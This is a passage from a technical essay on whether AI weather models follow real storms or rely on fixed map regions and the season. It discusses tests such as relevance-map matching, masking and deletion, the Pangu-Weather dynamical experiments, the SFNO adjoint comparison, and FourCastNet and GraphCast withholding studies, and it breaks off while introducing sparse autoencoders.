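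The Norwegian equivalent would be to compare each relevance map with the cyclones on the same calendar date in the other 45 years. With 840 events, that gives 37,800 comparisons for each lead time. These mismatched pairs preserve the season and the concentration of cyclones along the storm track, but remove any link to the weather on the day of the event. Moving the cyclone tracks sideways would be simpler, but it would push many of them off the storm track and so underestimate how often matches occur by chance.

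As the eye-movement study also describes, shuffling penalises a map for highlighting the centre even when people did look there. A network that follows storms will put most of its relevance on the storm track, so its shuffled match rate will be well above zero. The evidence therefore comes from the size of the drop from the real rate to the shuffled one.

### Days chosen because it rained

Shuffling across years leaves another problem. The team analysed only heavy-rain days and the six days before each, and a cyclone is usually near Norway when heavy rain falls there, whatever the network responds to. A single round patch drawn off the Norwegian coast without using the network could therefore match a cyclone in many of the 840 events. About 650 of the same-day matches are with cyclones in the European sector, mostly just offshore. If nearly all of those are close enough to the patch to count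 as matches, it would match on up to 77% of the heavy-rain days.

Image researchers found that such a baseline can be hard to beat. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) tested attribution methods with the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of a map lies on the object in question. On a standard set of photographs, always pointing at the centre was right 69.5% of the time, while LRP scored 68.1% on one of the networks. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Similarly, a cyclone tends to lie off the coast when Norway has heavy rain, so always pointing there could also score well. On a second set of photographs with more objects per picture, the centre scored only 27.7% and LRP 32.5%.

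The patch off Norway does much worse on the harder task of predicting one or two days ahead. European cyclones account for only about 250 of the 840 predictions one day ahead and about 50 two days ahead, so the patch would match in roughly 30% and 6% of cases, compared with 86% and 72% for the network. This rules out a single fixed patch of relevance near Norway, but the network's same-day rate of 93% is less impressive given that the patch might match in 77% of same-day cases.

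The team could measure the effect directly with a second kind of shuffling, which pairs the relevance map for one heavy-rain event with the cyclones of another event from the same month, at the same lead time. If a same-day match rate of, say, 80% held for these shuffled pairs, most of the matches would come from where cyclones usually are before rain in Norway.

The second referee wrote that the choice of days made little sense and that the preprint did not explain it clearly. The referee argued that unless readers know whether each prediction was right, they can't tell whether predictions based on cyclones are correct more often than others, or whether false alarms occur when a cyclone passes without bringing heavy rain. The referee asked for the matching results to be split into hits, false alarms, missed events and correct predictions of no heavy rain, a breakdown the June preprint does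 not contain. The team answered in a supplement to the discussion on 25 September.

The preprint's association rate combines hits with misses and leaves out false alarms, although both misses and false alarms are large groups. The eight test years should contain about 146 heavy-rain days. If a forecaster used the three-day forecast to flag the 146 days with the highest probabilities, and about 15% of the flags were correct, in line with the network's score at that lead time, there would be 22 hits, 124 misses and 124 false alarms. The network would have given the omitted false alarms higher probabilities than the misses.

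Sorting days into groups requires a cut-off. The weighted training inflates the network's outputs so much that the usual cut-off of 50% would flag any day that looked even slightly wetter than average. Setting the cut-off so that the number of flagged days equals the number of days with heavy rain avoids this problem.

The four groups alone would not distinguish a network that follows storms from one that relies on a fixed region, because both could respond to real cyclones on false-alarm days. The paths of those cyclones would help tell the two apart. A low that was heading for Bergen and turned away in the last few hours would have misled a human forecaster too. But if many false alarms involved lows that were already moving towards Greenland, which would not have misled a forecaster, that would suggest the network responds to little besides low pressure in the area.

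### A fixed box that matches every storm

The objection that matching can't answer, however well the controls work, comes from the way relevance is calculated. Consider a linear model that reads only the pressure in a box off Norway. The box has five points in a line from west to east, A to E, each 200 km from the next. Every point in the box has a weight of −1 and every point outside it has a weight of 0, so lower pressure raises the rain score. For a linear model with zero as the baseline, input times gradient, plain LRP and integrated gradients all give the same relevance:

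Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ

In this example, a storm lowers the pressure anomaly to −3 at its centre, −2 at 200 km and −1 at 400 km, and has no effect further out.

| Storm's centre | Relevance at A, B, C, D, E | Rain score | Distance from centre to peak relevance | Match within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At B | 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 0 km | Yes |
| At D | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 8 | 0 km | Yes |
| 400 km west of A | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 400 km | Yes |
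| 1,000 km west of A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No relevance | No |

Every storm that affects the box produces a match. When the storm moves from B to D, the relevance peak moves 400 km with it, although the model's weights have not changed. A researcher who saw only the maps could easily conclude that the model had located and followed the storm.

The match correctly shows that the storm's low pressure raised the score, and in that sense the model used the storm. But the model would give the same score to a storm at D that was about to turn north and miss Norway. A match therefore shows which weather contributed to the score that day, but not what rule the model would apply to a different storm.

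The box model would also produce the separate relevance peaks for pressure and wind inside the storms, which Guillaume-Castel and colleagues offer as evidence of more than overlap. The box model's pressure relevance is largest at the centre, where the anomaly is largest.

Suppose the box also gives a weight of 1 each to westerly and southerly wind, since both can push moist air towards the Norwegian mountains. Air circles a northern cyclone anticlockwise. If the wind has a standardised strength of 2 at 500 km from the centre, it is a westerly of 2 on the south side and a southerly of 2 on the east side, so the relevance is 2 in both places. To the south-east, the wind has westerly and southerly parts of about 1.4 each, so the relevance adds up to 2.8. On the north and west sides, the relevance is −2. At the centre, there is hardly any wind, so there is hardly any relevance. For a storm travelling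 east, the south-east is ahead and to the right, which is where the preprint's composite peaks.

A network that uses a fixed box would also match deeper lows more often, because doubling a storm's depth doubles its relevance in the box and makes it more likely to supply the strongest patch. The composites and pressures therefore cannot show whether the network uses a fixed region or follows storms, but they are strong evidence that it does not use only the date.

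The box model would behave differently from a network that needs an actual cyclone on days when a broad area of low pressure covers the box but has no centre that the tracker accepts. On those days, the box model would produce relevance in the box without a match. The 7% of same-day predictions with no matching cyclone may include such days. The second referee asked to see examples of these predictions, and they would be among the most useful maps to publish.

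The Bergen network is nonlinear, and its filters can detect the shape of a cyclone anywhere on the map. But its final layers have separate weights for each position, so it could easily learn something close to a fixed box by detecting lows with the filters and then giving weight to the detections near Norway.

The most direct control is to build the rival model by fitting a linear model to pressure and wind in a fixed box. The team could then compute its relevance maps for the same 840 events and put them through the same matching procedure. If the rival also matched about 90% of the time on the day of the rain, the 93% would be weak evidence of how the network works. The rival would also show how much forecast skill a fixed region provides. Other controls need altered weather, such as moving the whole weather pattern to other longitudes, as researchers have done with GraphCast.

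### Why relevance moves upstream

The matches shift upstream at longer lead times, and Guillaume-Castel and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictions agree with the paths of real cyclones. A single box off Norway can't reproduce that shift, but a separate box for each lead time could.

Each of the network's seven outputs has its own weights for the last 128 units. If different units respond to low pressure off Norway, near Iceland and south of Greenland, each output only has to give weight to the units that predict rain at its lead time. Training would favour that solution, because cyclones that will bring rain in two days tend to be near Iceland today.

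The network also has little direct information about where a cyclone is going. Each prediction uses maps from a single day, so the network can't compare the cyclone's positions over time. It could infer the direction from the surrounding pressure and low-level wind, but the input contains none of the upper-level winds that help steer a storm. The preprint describes predictions at successive lead times as consistent with a cyclone's path, meaning that the relevance in separate predictions from separate maps falls on the positions the cyclone passed through.

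Because storms travel at different speeds, fixed boxes become less precise as the lead time grows. If storms travel between 500 and 1,000 km a day, those that will arrive tomorrow are spread over 500 km today, and those that will arrive in three days are spread over 1,500 km. A box that wide would also include many storms that arrive on another day or never. This could explain some of the fall in forecast skill, but a network that follows storms would also lose skill, because storms change speed and many haven't formed yet.

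The second referee noticed that, three and four days before the rain, more of the cyclones that later bring it are in the West Atlantic than the network's matches there would suggest. The referee took this as a possible sign that the network is less accurate at tracking cyclones from day to day. Relying on a fixed region would explain the difference well, because if the relevant weights lie mainly on the East Atlantic, storms still further west contribute little. Weak or young cyclones would have the same effect, since a shallow low produces less relevance wherever it is.

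Maps could also move upstream with lead time, even without lead-time boxes, if they simply highlighted the deepest Atlantic low. The α1β0 rule tends to highlight strong features of the input, and the strongest feature on an Atlantic map two days before heavy rain is often the cyclone that will bring it. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* describes a method that passes back only positive fractions and, for non-negative activity, uses the same formula as α1β0. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the method's map for "elephant" still highlighted the zebra.

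*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reduces the problem by computing a second map with the signs of the final weights reversed and subtracting it from the first. This leaves the evidence that favours the elephant over everything else. For one network, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 72.3% on difficult photographs, which had small objects and at least one other kind of object present. A similar subtraction for the Bergen network would show whether the six-day output has its own pattern of relevance or highlights the same lows as the other outputs.

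An even simpler comparison, which needs no relevance map, would record which of the three Atlantic and European sectors contains the deepest low for each of the 5,880 predictions. If the counts by sector are similar to the network's, the upstream shift reflects the team's selection of days more than the network's behavior.

The strongest test on unaltered weather compares the network's average probabilities for two groups of days. All the days have a low of similar depth at nearly the same point near Iceland, but only in one group did that low bring heavy rain to Norway the next day. The averages would be about the same if the network responds only to low pressure in an Iceland box, whereas a network that uses the storm's path would give a higher probability to the storms that went on to Norway. The comparison has to include days without heavy rain, so the team would need the cases that the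 second referee asked for. A difference would still leave some doubt, because a model that used the wind in a second fixed region could also distinguish some of the paths.

### How much of the prediction a match covers

A patch needs only 10% of the positive relevance to count, and only one of its cells has to be near a cyclone. For example, a long patch of 60 cells could hold 11% of the relevance, spread evenly, and have six cells inside a cyclone's circle. Only about 1% of the relevance would then be inside the circle, but the prediction would still count as a match if no other patch were stronger.

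Such cases may be rare. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues found that one to three patches usually dominate a map, so the winning patch probably holds far more than 11%, though the preprint doesn't give the distribution of that share. The second referee asked how often the procedure discards a patch for being too weak, and how often it has to split a large patch that spans several cyclones.

The team argues that its results depend little on the 0.1% threshold for individual cells, because most patches peak well above it. The same patches would therefore probably appear at a slightly different threshold. But the threshold also determines how far a patch extends, and a larger patch is more likely to touch a cyclone. Repeating the analysis at half and at double the threshold would show whether the association rate changes.

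Image researchers have run into the same difficulty with the pointing game. The problem in *Playing the network backward* (2026) was a rule that counts a hit when any of the highest-valued pixels in a map lies on the object. Some methods give one value to a whole block of pixels, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the highest value, and a block that large easily touches the object. Drawing a single pixel at random from the block removed most of the advantage of two such methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. An equivalent test for the Bergen maps would draw one cell from each winning patch, favoring cells with more relevance, and check whether that cell lies within 500 km of a cyclone.

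*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) reports that earlier researchers had found the original pointing game too forgiving and extended it to all the relevant points. Another version, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) calls the energy-based pointing game, avoids a yes-or-no decision. It divides the relevance inside the object by the relevance in the whole map. For a cyclone, that would be

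E = (positive relevance within 500 km of the centre) / (all positive relevance)

A map with relevance spread evenly would have an E of about 0.35% for one cyclone and 6% for all 17 together. In the long-patch example, E is about 1%, while a prediction that depended almost entirely on one storm could have an E of 80% or more. Publishing the average E at each lead time would show whether relevance is concentrated on cyclones or only overlaps them.

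Neither E nor the association rate measures how strongly the network predicted rain. The box model's score was 8 for a storm at B and 1 for a storm 400 km west of A, but each counts as one match. Reporting the association rate separately for high and low outputs would correct this. If the network uses cyclones to recognise heavy rain, the rate should be highest where the output is highest.

### Training years and the season

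About 550 of the 840 events come from the years the network was trained on. A large network can partly memorise its training days, and a match with a storm would not reveal this. A deep low is often the most distinctive feature of a day's weather map, so the relevance could fall in the same place whether the network had recognised the day or learned how storms behave. The second referee asked why the team chose a training event, the storm of August 2005, as its main example. The same maps for an event after 2016 would be more convincing.

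The network scored 0.60 on same-day rain in years it had not seen, which is evidence against memorisation as an explanation for its results at short lead times. At three days it scored 0.15, so there is less evidence that the rule behind the 54% association rate works on new weather.

The team could check this without retraining anything. The test years contain roughly 146 events, which is enough for a useful estimate. If the true same-day rate is 93%, the rate in a sample of that size would usually fall within four percentage points of it. For a true three-day rate of 54%, the margin is about eight points. These margins are slightly too narrow because heavy-rain days often come in succession, so they are not independent. Even so, a drop from 93% to 80% in the test years would be easy to see.

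The season is harder to exclude, because it can contribute to relevance in the same places as storms do. The anomalies still include the seasonal cycle, so a winter map has a broad negative pressure anomaly around Iceland even before a storm arrives.

Suppose that winter lowers the anomaly by 0.5 at each of 400 cells around Iceland, and that a storm lowers it by a further 2 on average at 57 of those cells. With a weight of −1 everywhere, the season contributes 200 to the relevance and the storm 114. Each cell outside the storm has about 0.16% of the total, above the 0.1% threshold, so all 400 cells join into one patch. If the storm is the only cyclone within reach, the procedure assigns the whole patch to it and counts the prediction as a match with 100% of the relevance, although the storm supplied only 36% of it.

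The composites suggest that the real effect is smaller, because relevance for pressure drops sharply outside the storm, whereas a strong seasonal contribution would keep it higher there. But the composites combine all lead times, and about three-quarters of the matches have lead times of three days or less. A seasonal contribution could therefore be important at five or six days and barely visible in the average.

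One baseline, a forecast that repeats the current day's outcome, does slightly better than a constant probability. The second referee asked whether this is because heavy rain lasts several days or because a wet day is more likely to fall in a wet season. The same question applies to the relevance maps. Subtracting a separate mean for each calendar day and retraining the network would remove most of the seasonal background from the input. If the association rate at five and six days then stayed near 30%, the season could not be the main reason for it, and comparison with the shuffled dates would show how much of the remaining association was coincidence.

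## Removing, altering and withholding storms

Comparisons between relevance maps and tracked storms use real weather, in which the storm, its surroundings and the season occur together. To separate their effects, researchers can change the input and rerun the model, or leave certain storms out of the training data. These tests measure the forecast, so the results don't depend on how an attribution method divides relevance.

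### What each test should show

When a storm is about to bring heavy rain to a region, a researcher can delete it from the model's input by replacing the weather in and around it with average values, or keep the storm and make everything else average. They can also move the storm, or make small changes to the input to see which affect the forecast most. In a withholding test, the researcher trains a new model without strong storms from one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic, and then gives it real storms from that basin.

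The table shows what to expect from a model that relies on place and season, one that uses the weather in a fixed region, and one that tracks storms.

| Test | Geographic shortcut | Fixed-region reading | Storm-following reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the storm | No change | Rain less likely if the storm was in the region | Rain less likely |
| Keep only the storm | Usual rate for the season | Rain likely if the storm is in the region | Rain likely if the storm is still on course |
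| Move the storm | No change | Rain less likely once the storm leaves the region | Depends on the storm's new path and arrival time |
| Change the weather slightly | No response | Response only to changes inside the region | Response to changes that strengthen or steer the storm |
| Withhold one basin's strong storms from training | Usual weather in every basin | Misses strong storms in that basin | Still forecasts strong storms in that basin |

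Deleting the storm or keeping only the storm can rule out a pure geographic shortcut, but neither test does much to distinguish a model that uses a fixed region from one that follows the storm. The box model from the previous section, which adds up low pressure at five fixed points, gives a rain score of 8 when a storm is at point B. Deleting the storm reduces the score to 0, and keeping only the storm leaves it at 8. A model that follows the storm would respond in much the same way.

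Keeping only the storm can also make a good model look bad. The surrounding winds steer a cyclone, so a model that follows storms may become less certain when those winds are removed.

Deleting a cyclone from the input to the Bergen rain network of Guillaume-Castel and colleagues would mean setting the anomalies to zero in the roughly 57 cells within 500 km of it. An output of 50% corresponds to the ordinary chance of heavy rain, so if the output stayed well above that after the deletion, the rest of the map or the season would have to be raising it.

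### Deleting the most relevant points in Aurora

*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* used deletion to check its relevance maps for the Great Storm of 1987. LRP normally starts from an output score, but this paper started from the internal activity over Europe in a small version of Aurora. The resulting map shows which inputs shaped that activity, so connecting it to a forecast required a second step.

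They masked the 1% of grid points with the highest relevance in an area covering the North Atlantic and Europe, about 1,000 points, and ran the forecast again. They then did the same with randomly chosen points. The impact ratio is

D = (mean squared change after masking relevant points) / (mean squared change after masking random points)

where the change is the difference from Aurora's original forecast of sea-level pressure over Europe. The two values were about 53,000 and 16,000, which gives a ratio of 3.31. If the pressures are in pascals, the unit ERA5 uses, the typical changes were about 2.3 and 1.3 hPa. The ratio compares forecasts with each other and not with the weather that followed, so it shows that the forecast changed more, not that it became less accurate.

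Part of the ratio could come from location alone. Europe makes up about 38% of the grid points in the area the researchers searched. If the European forecast were affected only by masked points in Europe, and each of those points added equally to the mean squared change, then masking random points only in Europe would give a ratio of 1/0.38, or about 2.6, without a relevance map.

The highlighted points also lie along the storm's head and fronts, while random points are scattered, so Aurora can more easily fill in a missing random value from its neighbours. A fairer control would mask the same shape in a quieter part of Europe.

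The researchers conclude that Aurora does not rely on static geographical shortcuts, but the ratio supports only the weaker claim that the highlighted points matter more than random ones in this storm. Masking the terrain as well would test the shortcut more directly. Moving the storm would also be informative, because Aurora's attention layers, which exchange information between locations, rely entirely on an encoding of absolute position, whereas most models of this type also have a built-in measure of the distance between two points.

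The same study found that season accounted for 24.1% of the variation in Aurora's internal activity over the United States in 2005, more than any other source. The 17 storm days did not form a separate group from the 30 calm days. But the study summarised the activity over the whole region, which hides each storm's position, so these results do not mean that Aurora uses season instead of storms.

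The objection that deletion creates impossible weather applies here too. In the Aurora study, masking more than about 5% of the points disrupted how the model processes patches of the map, whichever points were chosen, so the researchers masked only 1%. Their random mask gives an estimate of how much the editing alone changes the forecast, but only if it is as unnatural as the mask it is compared with.

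### Adding one storm to average weather

Making the edit physically consistent is another way to meet the objection. Hakim and Masanam (2023) did this with the global model Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They added a single disturbance to average weather for the season, which comes close to keeping only the storm.

Average weather is smoother than any real day, and a model would normally change it from one step to the next. To prevent this, Hakim and Masanam subtracted that change at every step:

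x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − (N(m) − m)

where N is one step of Pangu-Weather and m is the average state. If x(t) equals m, then x(t+1) does too. Any weather that develops must therefore come from the disturbance.

For the mid-latitude experiment, the researchers chose a point east of Japan, at the start of the North Pacific storm track. They calculated how every variable at every location typically differs from normal when the 500 hPa height at that point is unusual. The result was a low with the winds, temperatures and humidity that usually accompany it. They then multiplied the pattern by a smooth function that falls to zero 2,000 km from the point, so the disturbance had no sharp edge.

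After two days, a surface cyclone had formed east of the upper-level low. By day four, a chain of highs and lows had reached western North America, and smaller cyclones were forming behind the first. This is how storms usually develop over the North Pacific. In summer conditions, the same kind of disturbance produced much weaker cyclones.

The researchers also averaged the winter background around each circle of latitude, which removes differences between regions at the same latitude, such as the Pacific and Asia. A similar chain of weather systems still formed and had spread towards Europe by day ten. This is evidence that the model does not depend strongly on the usual weather at particular longitudes.

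The hurricane experiment is better evidence against a geographic shortcut. Hakim and Masanam placed lows of different strengths in the tropical Atlantic, at 15°N, 40°W, in average July–September weather. Lows less than about 5 hPa below normal did not intensify, while deeper ones grew rapidly. When they set the humidity to zero, a low that had become a hurricane in an earlier run quickly decayed. Location and season were the same in every run, so neither can explain the different outcomes.

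However, the low starts where real hurricanes often develop, so a model that had learned to intensify moist lows only in that part of the Atlantic would also pass. Placing the same low in another suitable ocean basin would test for this shortcut.

Hakim and Masanam also started Pangu-Weather from an impossible state. They lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 metres near 40°N but left the wind, temperature and every other level unchanged. In the real atmosphere, wind would already be blowing around such a low. The model produced a wind of about 5 metres per second towards the low after one hour, and about 10 after three hours. By six hours, the wind had turned almost parallel to the height contours, and the low had weakened from 100 to 58 metres below normal.

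This agrees with theory, in which air first accelerates towards low pressure and the Earth's rotation then turns it. When the researchers moved the disturbance to the equator, where this effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly. The right response depends on latitude, so a model that ignored location would have got it wrong.

An unnatural input therefore doesn't always make a neural model fail. The objection is stronger for the dry hurricane. A storm without moisture should decay, but a model might also weaken it because the training data contained no air without water vapour. Reducing the humidity in steps would help separate these two explanations, since moderate reductions stay closer to real weather.

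Hakim and Masanam compared their results with theory and earlier research, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model. The agreement is good evidence of broadly realistic behaviour, but it doesn't show how accurate the speeds and strengths are.

### Small changes and the adjoint

Researchers can also make edits small enough that the weather remains realistic. The adjoint, a well-established tool in physics-based forecasting, calculates the effects of such edits. It works backwards through a forecast model to find how a small change anywhere in the starting conditions would affect one chosen result, such as the wind over a particular area.

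Suppose an extra 1 g/kg of moisture at some point strengthens the wind by 0.2 metres per second after six hours, and each extra metre per second at six hours adds 1.5 metres per second at twelve hours. The sensitivity of the final wind to that moisture is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 metres per second for each g/kg. An adjoint multiplies and adds up such factors for every starting value at once. Without it, a researcher would need a separate forecast for each value.

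In matrix form, a small starting change δx₀ becomes M δx₀ at the end of the forecast, where each entry of M gives the effect of one starting value on one final value. If g is the gradient of the chosen result K with respect to the final weather, then

δK = gᵀ M δx₀ = (Mᵀ g)ᵀ δx₀

Here, Mᵀ is the adjoint, and Mᵀg is the map of sensitivities. Higgs (2026) points out that the gradient of a neural network is closely related to this calculation. An adjoint can therefore provide a reference based on known physics, which relevance maps usually lack.

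Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, made this comparison for Cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. The storm formed south of the Azores and crossed Portugal and northern Spain on its way to France. The chosen result was the average kinetic energy of the near-surface wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours after the start:

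KE = ½ × average of (u² + v²)

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds. The neural model was SFNO, a successor to FourCastNet designed for a sphere, and its gradient had to pass back through six 6-hour steps. The reference came from a 2014 study that used the adjoint of COAMPS, a US Navy weather model.

Both models were most sensitive to a narrow strip of moist air stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. More moisture in the strip, and less on either side, would strengthen the later wind. Their sensitivities to the north–south wind also had the same S-shaped pattern west of Portugal. The neural model's sensitivities were generally smoother and had lower peaks.

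The researchers compared patterns by eye and did not calculate a score for the agreement, because the two models started from different analyses and some of their variables differed. For example, one model used relative humidity and the other used specific humidity.

They then tested the gradient by changing the starting weather by amounts that matched the usual uncertainty in an analysis, at most about 1 metre per second for wind and 1°C for temperature. The altered state is about as plausible as the original, so this test is a good response to the objection about impossible weather.

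After 36 hours, the changes had typically altered the kinetic energy by 15 to 50 m²/s², with peaks of about 70. The original forecast had values above 200, and 200 corresponds to a wind of 20 metres per second. Adding 50 raises that wind to about 22. Reversing the sign of the starting changes gave nearly the opposite result, which suggests the storm's response was roughly proportional to the change.

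A control experiment moved the changes to the starting conditions 20° west, or 20° west and 25° north, into areas of low sensitivity. The forecast hardly changed, so the strengthening of the storm probably depended on more than the size of the changes. The control shows that the position of the changes matters, but because the storm itself was not moved, it doesn't show that the model would respond the same way to a storm elsewhere.

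How the sensitivity changes with lead time is more informative. When Baño-Medina and colleagues increased the lead time from 24 to 48 hours, the areas of highest sensitivity moved west, against the prevailing wind. The Bergen network has separate weights for each lead time, but SFNO uses the same weights at every six-hour step, so it cannot simply store one fixed region for 24 hours and another for 48.

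Some of SFNO's sensitivities were not physically reasonable. Its forecast responded to changes high in the atmosphere that, as far as the researchers know, have no physical link to the low-level wind 36 hours later. Its heavy dependence on geopotential also partly masked the influence of other variables. The storm's pressure changed less than in the physics-based experiment, which suggests the model had not fully learned how moisture, wind and pressure affect each other.

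Xynthia was also in the training data. The researchers argue that memorisation is unlikely because the storm accounted for only 0.01% of the training samples and took an unusual path. This is reasonable, but repeating the experiment with a storm from after 2015, when SFNO's training data end, would provide stronger evidence.

A model of this type can also lose physical relationships during training. In *Watch an AI Weather Model Learn (and Unlearn) Tropical Cyclones*, Baiman, Mahesh and Barnes (2026) saved checkpoints of an SFNO throughout training and found that, for some tropical cyclones, it learned information about intensity and later lost it. This tended to happen in unusually moist surroundings. They suggest that the model may have unlearned the relationship between moisture and storm strength, so one trained version may respond sensibly to moisture while another does not.

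Backpropagation can use the complete neural model, whereas an adjoint relies on a linearised version of the physical model. But any gradient describes very small changes and can mislead about larger ones, particularly at long lead times. Baño-Medina and colleagues are therefore only partly right to say that neural gradients avoid the linear assumptions that limit adjoints to forecasts of a few days.

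### Steering a storm with small edits

Researchers can also use gradients to find realistic ways to change a cyclone's path without changing where it starts. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. It used gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes to the starting analysis that would produce a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US coast in 2012.

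The altered Fiona followed a track like Sandy's, and its minimum pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. Hakim and Agrawal found similar solutions for four other Atlantic hurricanes. They wanted plausible disasters to study, but their method could also produce realistic maps for the test that steers a low near Iceland towards Greenland instead of Norway.

However, small edits aren't necessarily physically sound. Gradient descent looks for any edit that changes the model's forecast, and that edit could rely on a flaw in the model, such as SFNO's odd response to the upper atmosphere. Running an independent physics-based model from the same altered initial conditions would show whether the storm also follows the new path there.

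### Training without strong storms

Withholding storms avoids the problem of edited inputs, because the researcher changes the training data and tests the model on real weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data to create an artificial gray swan. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record doesn't contain one.

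They made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, about 25% of the data |
| Rand | The same number of samples at random, but none with strong storms |
| noWP | Samples with such low pressure in the tropical Western Pacific |
| noNA | Samples with such low pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

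The 988 hPa limit roughly corresponds to storms of Category 3 and above on the five-category hurricane scale. For each set, Sun and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting weights, 25 in total. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018–2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, which roughly corresponds to Category 5 in ERA5. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

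The Full and Rand networks forecast the strongest storms fairly well, although they tended to make them too weak. The noTC networks failed to forecast these storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts weakened the storm at first and then kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. When forecasts started from storms already below 988 hPa, the noTC networks weakened them towards the pressure range in their training data.

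The shorter training record can't explain this, because Rand's record was equally short. Average forecast scores didn't reveal the problem, since all three versions had similar skill for global weather and for weaker tropical cyclones. noTC also predicted the paths of the strong storms about as well as Full did. Storm paths depend mainly on the surrounding winds, which are not unusual, so a model can follow a storm's position and still get its strength badly wrong.

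The noTC training data included many mid-latitude cyclones with pressures below 988 hPa. These didn't help, probably because very low pressure nearly always comes with strong wind in the tropics but can also occur with light wind in the mid-latitudes. The networks therefore hadn't learned a rule for low pressure that worked in every kind of storm.

### What transfer between basins shows

The networks whose training data lacked strong storms from only one basin did much better in that basin than noTC. They forecast that all the tested storms would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, noWP was about as accurate as Full.

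Unlike noTC, noNA did not fail in the Atlantic, so some of what FourCastNet learned about how strong storms develop must apply across basins. In an article for SIAM News, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the model "did not overfit on location-specific data" and learned structures that different regions share.

That wording is a little too strong, because noWP and noNA were still less accurate than Full. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two models may have had fewer strong storms to learn from. This is plausible for noWP, since about 51% of the samples removed from noTC involved storms in the Western Pacific. The North Atlantic accounted for about 9%, so noNA kept most of those samples. Its lower accuracy could mean that location still mattered.

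At most seven of the 20 test storms were in the Atlantic, so this evidence is weak. A better control would remove the same number of strong-storm samples as noNA, but take them from all basins. If a network trained without those samples did better in the Atlantic than noNA, the difference would measure how much FourCastNet depends on location.

Learning a rule that works in several basins also doesn't mean learning all the physics. In a mature tropical cyclone, the inward pull of the pressure difference nearly balances the outward effects of the curved path and the Earth's rotation:

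g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. ERA5 storms satisfy this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both Full and noTC did not. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports similar departures near the centres of storms generated by two AI models, even when the wind fields looked realistic.

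Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect newer models to have the same difficulty with unprecedented storms because they learn in a similar way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined three more recent models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. Both operational models it assessed outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. That is encouraging for practical forecasting, but only retraining without strong storms would show whether these models can extrapolate from weaker ones.

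### Record rain in Dubai

The most recent withholding experiment is closer to the Norwegian problem because it concerns rain from mid-latitude weather systems. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. ERA5 has 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide, while the previous maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

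GraphCast could have extrapolated from weaker storms in Dubai or learned from equally heavy rain in similar storms elsewhere. The researchers call the second possibility translocation. To test it, they continued training the model on data in which they limited rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area to 30 mm in 12 hours. They left Dubai's record unchanged.

The new version forecast only just over 30 mm for the 2024 event. It still predicted the large-scale winds and pressure correctly, and its average global skill hardly changed. Altering rain elsewhere in the world changed the forecast for Dubai, so GraphCast could not have been using a separate rainfall rule for each location.

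The experiment provides less evidence about how GraphCast originally learned to forecast such heavy rain, because the extra training may have taught it a new and false rule that storms of this kind never produce much more than 30 mm. Dubai's own record could hardly contradict that rule, since rainfall there had never exceeded 33 mm. Training a model from scratch without the heavier storms would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation for GraphCast.

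The Bergen network would take much less computing to retrain, because it is tiny compared with FourCastNet. Each of the 25 FourCastNet networks took about seven days to train on four graphics processors, or roughly 700 processor-days in total. The Bergen team could leave out heavy-rain days on which the cyclone approached from the south-west, retrain the network, and then test it on those storms. Its filters could still detect the cyclones, but its position-dependent final layers would have been trained on few examples that link lows in that area with rain in Norway.

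## Internal features that follow the weather and features fixed to the grid

Deleting storms from the input or withholding them from the training data shows how a forecast depends on each, but not which internal calculations are responsible. To study those calculations, researchers first have to break the model's internal activity into parts they can compare with the weather. Several groups have done this since late 2025 with sparse autoencoders, mostly on GraphCast.

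### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each node of GraphCast's mesh holds 512 numbers, and any one of them is hard to interpret because it can be large for several unrelated reasons. Suppose each node had only two numbers, which were (3, 0) in moist air, (0, 4) in cold air and (3, 4) in a cyclone. The first number would be 3 in both moist air and a cyclone, so you would need both numbers to identify a cyclone.

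A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such combinations from examples, in three steps:

1. An encoder compares the numbers at a node with a long list of directions and gives each direction a score, called its activation.
2. The autoencoder keeps the k highest activations and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining direction by its activation and adds up the results, to rebuild the original numbers.

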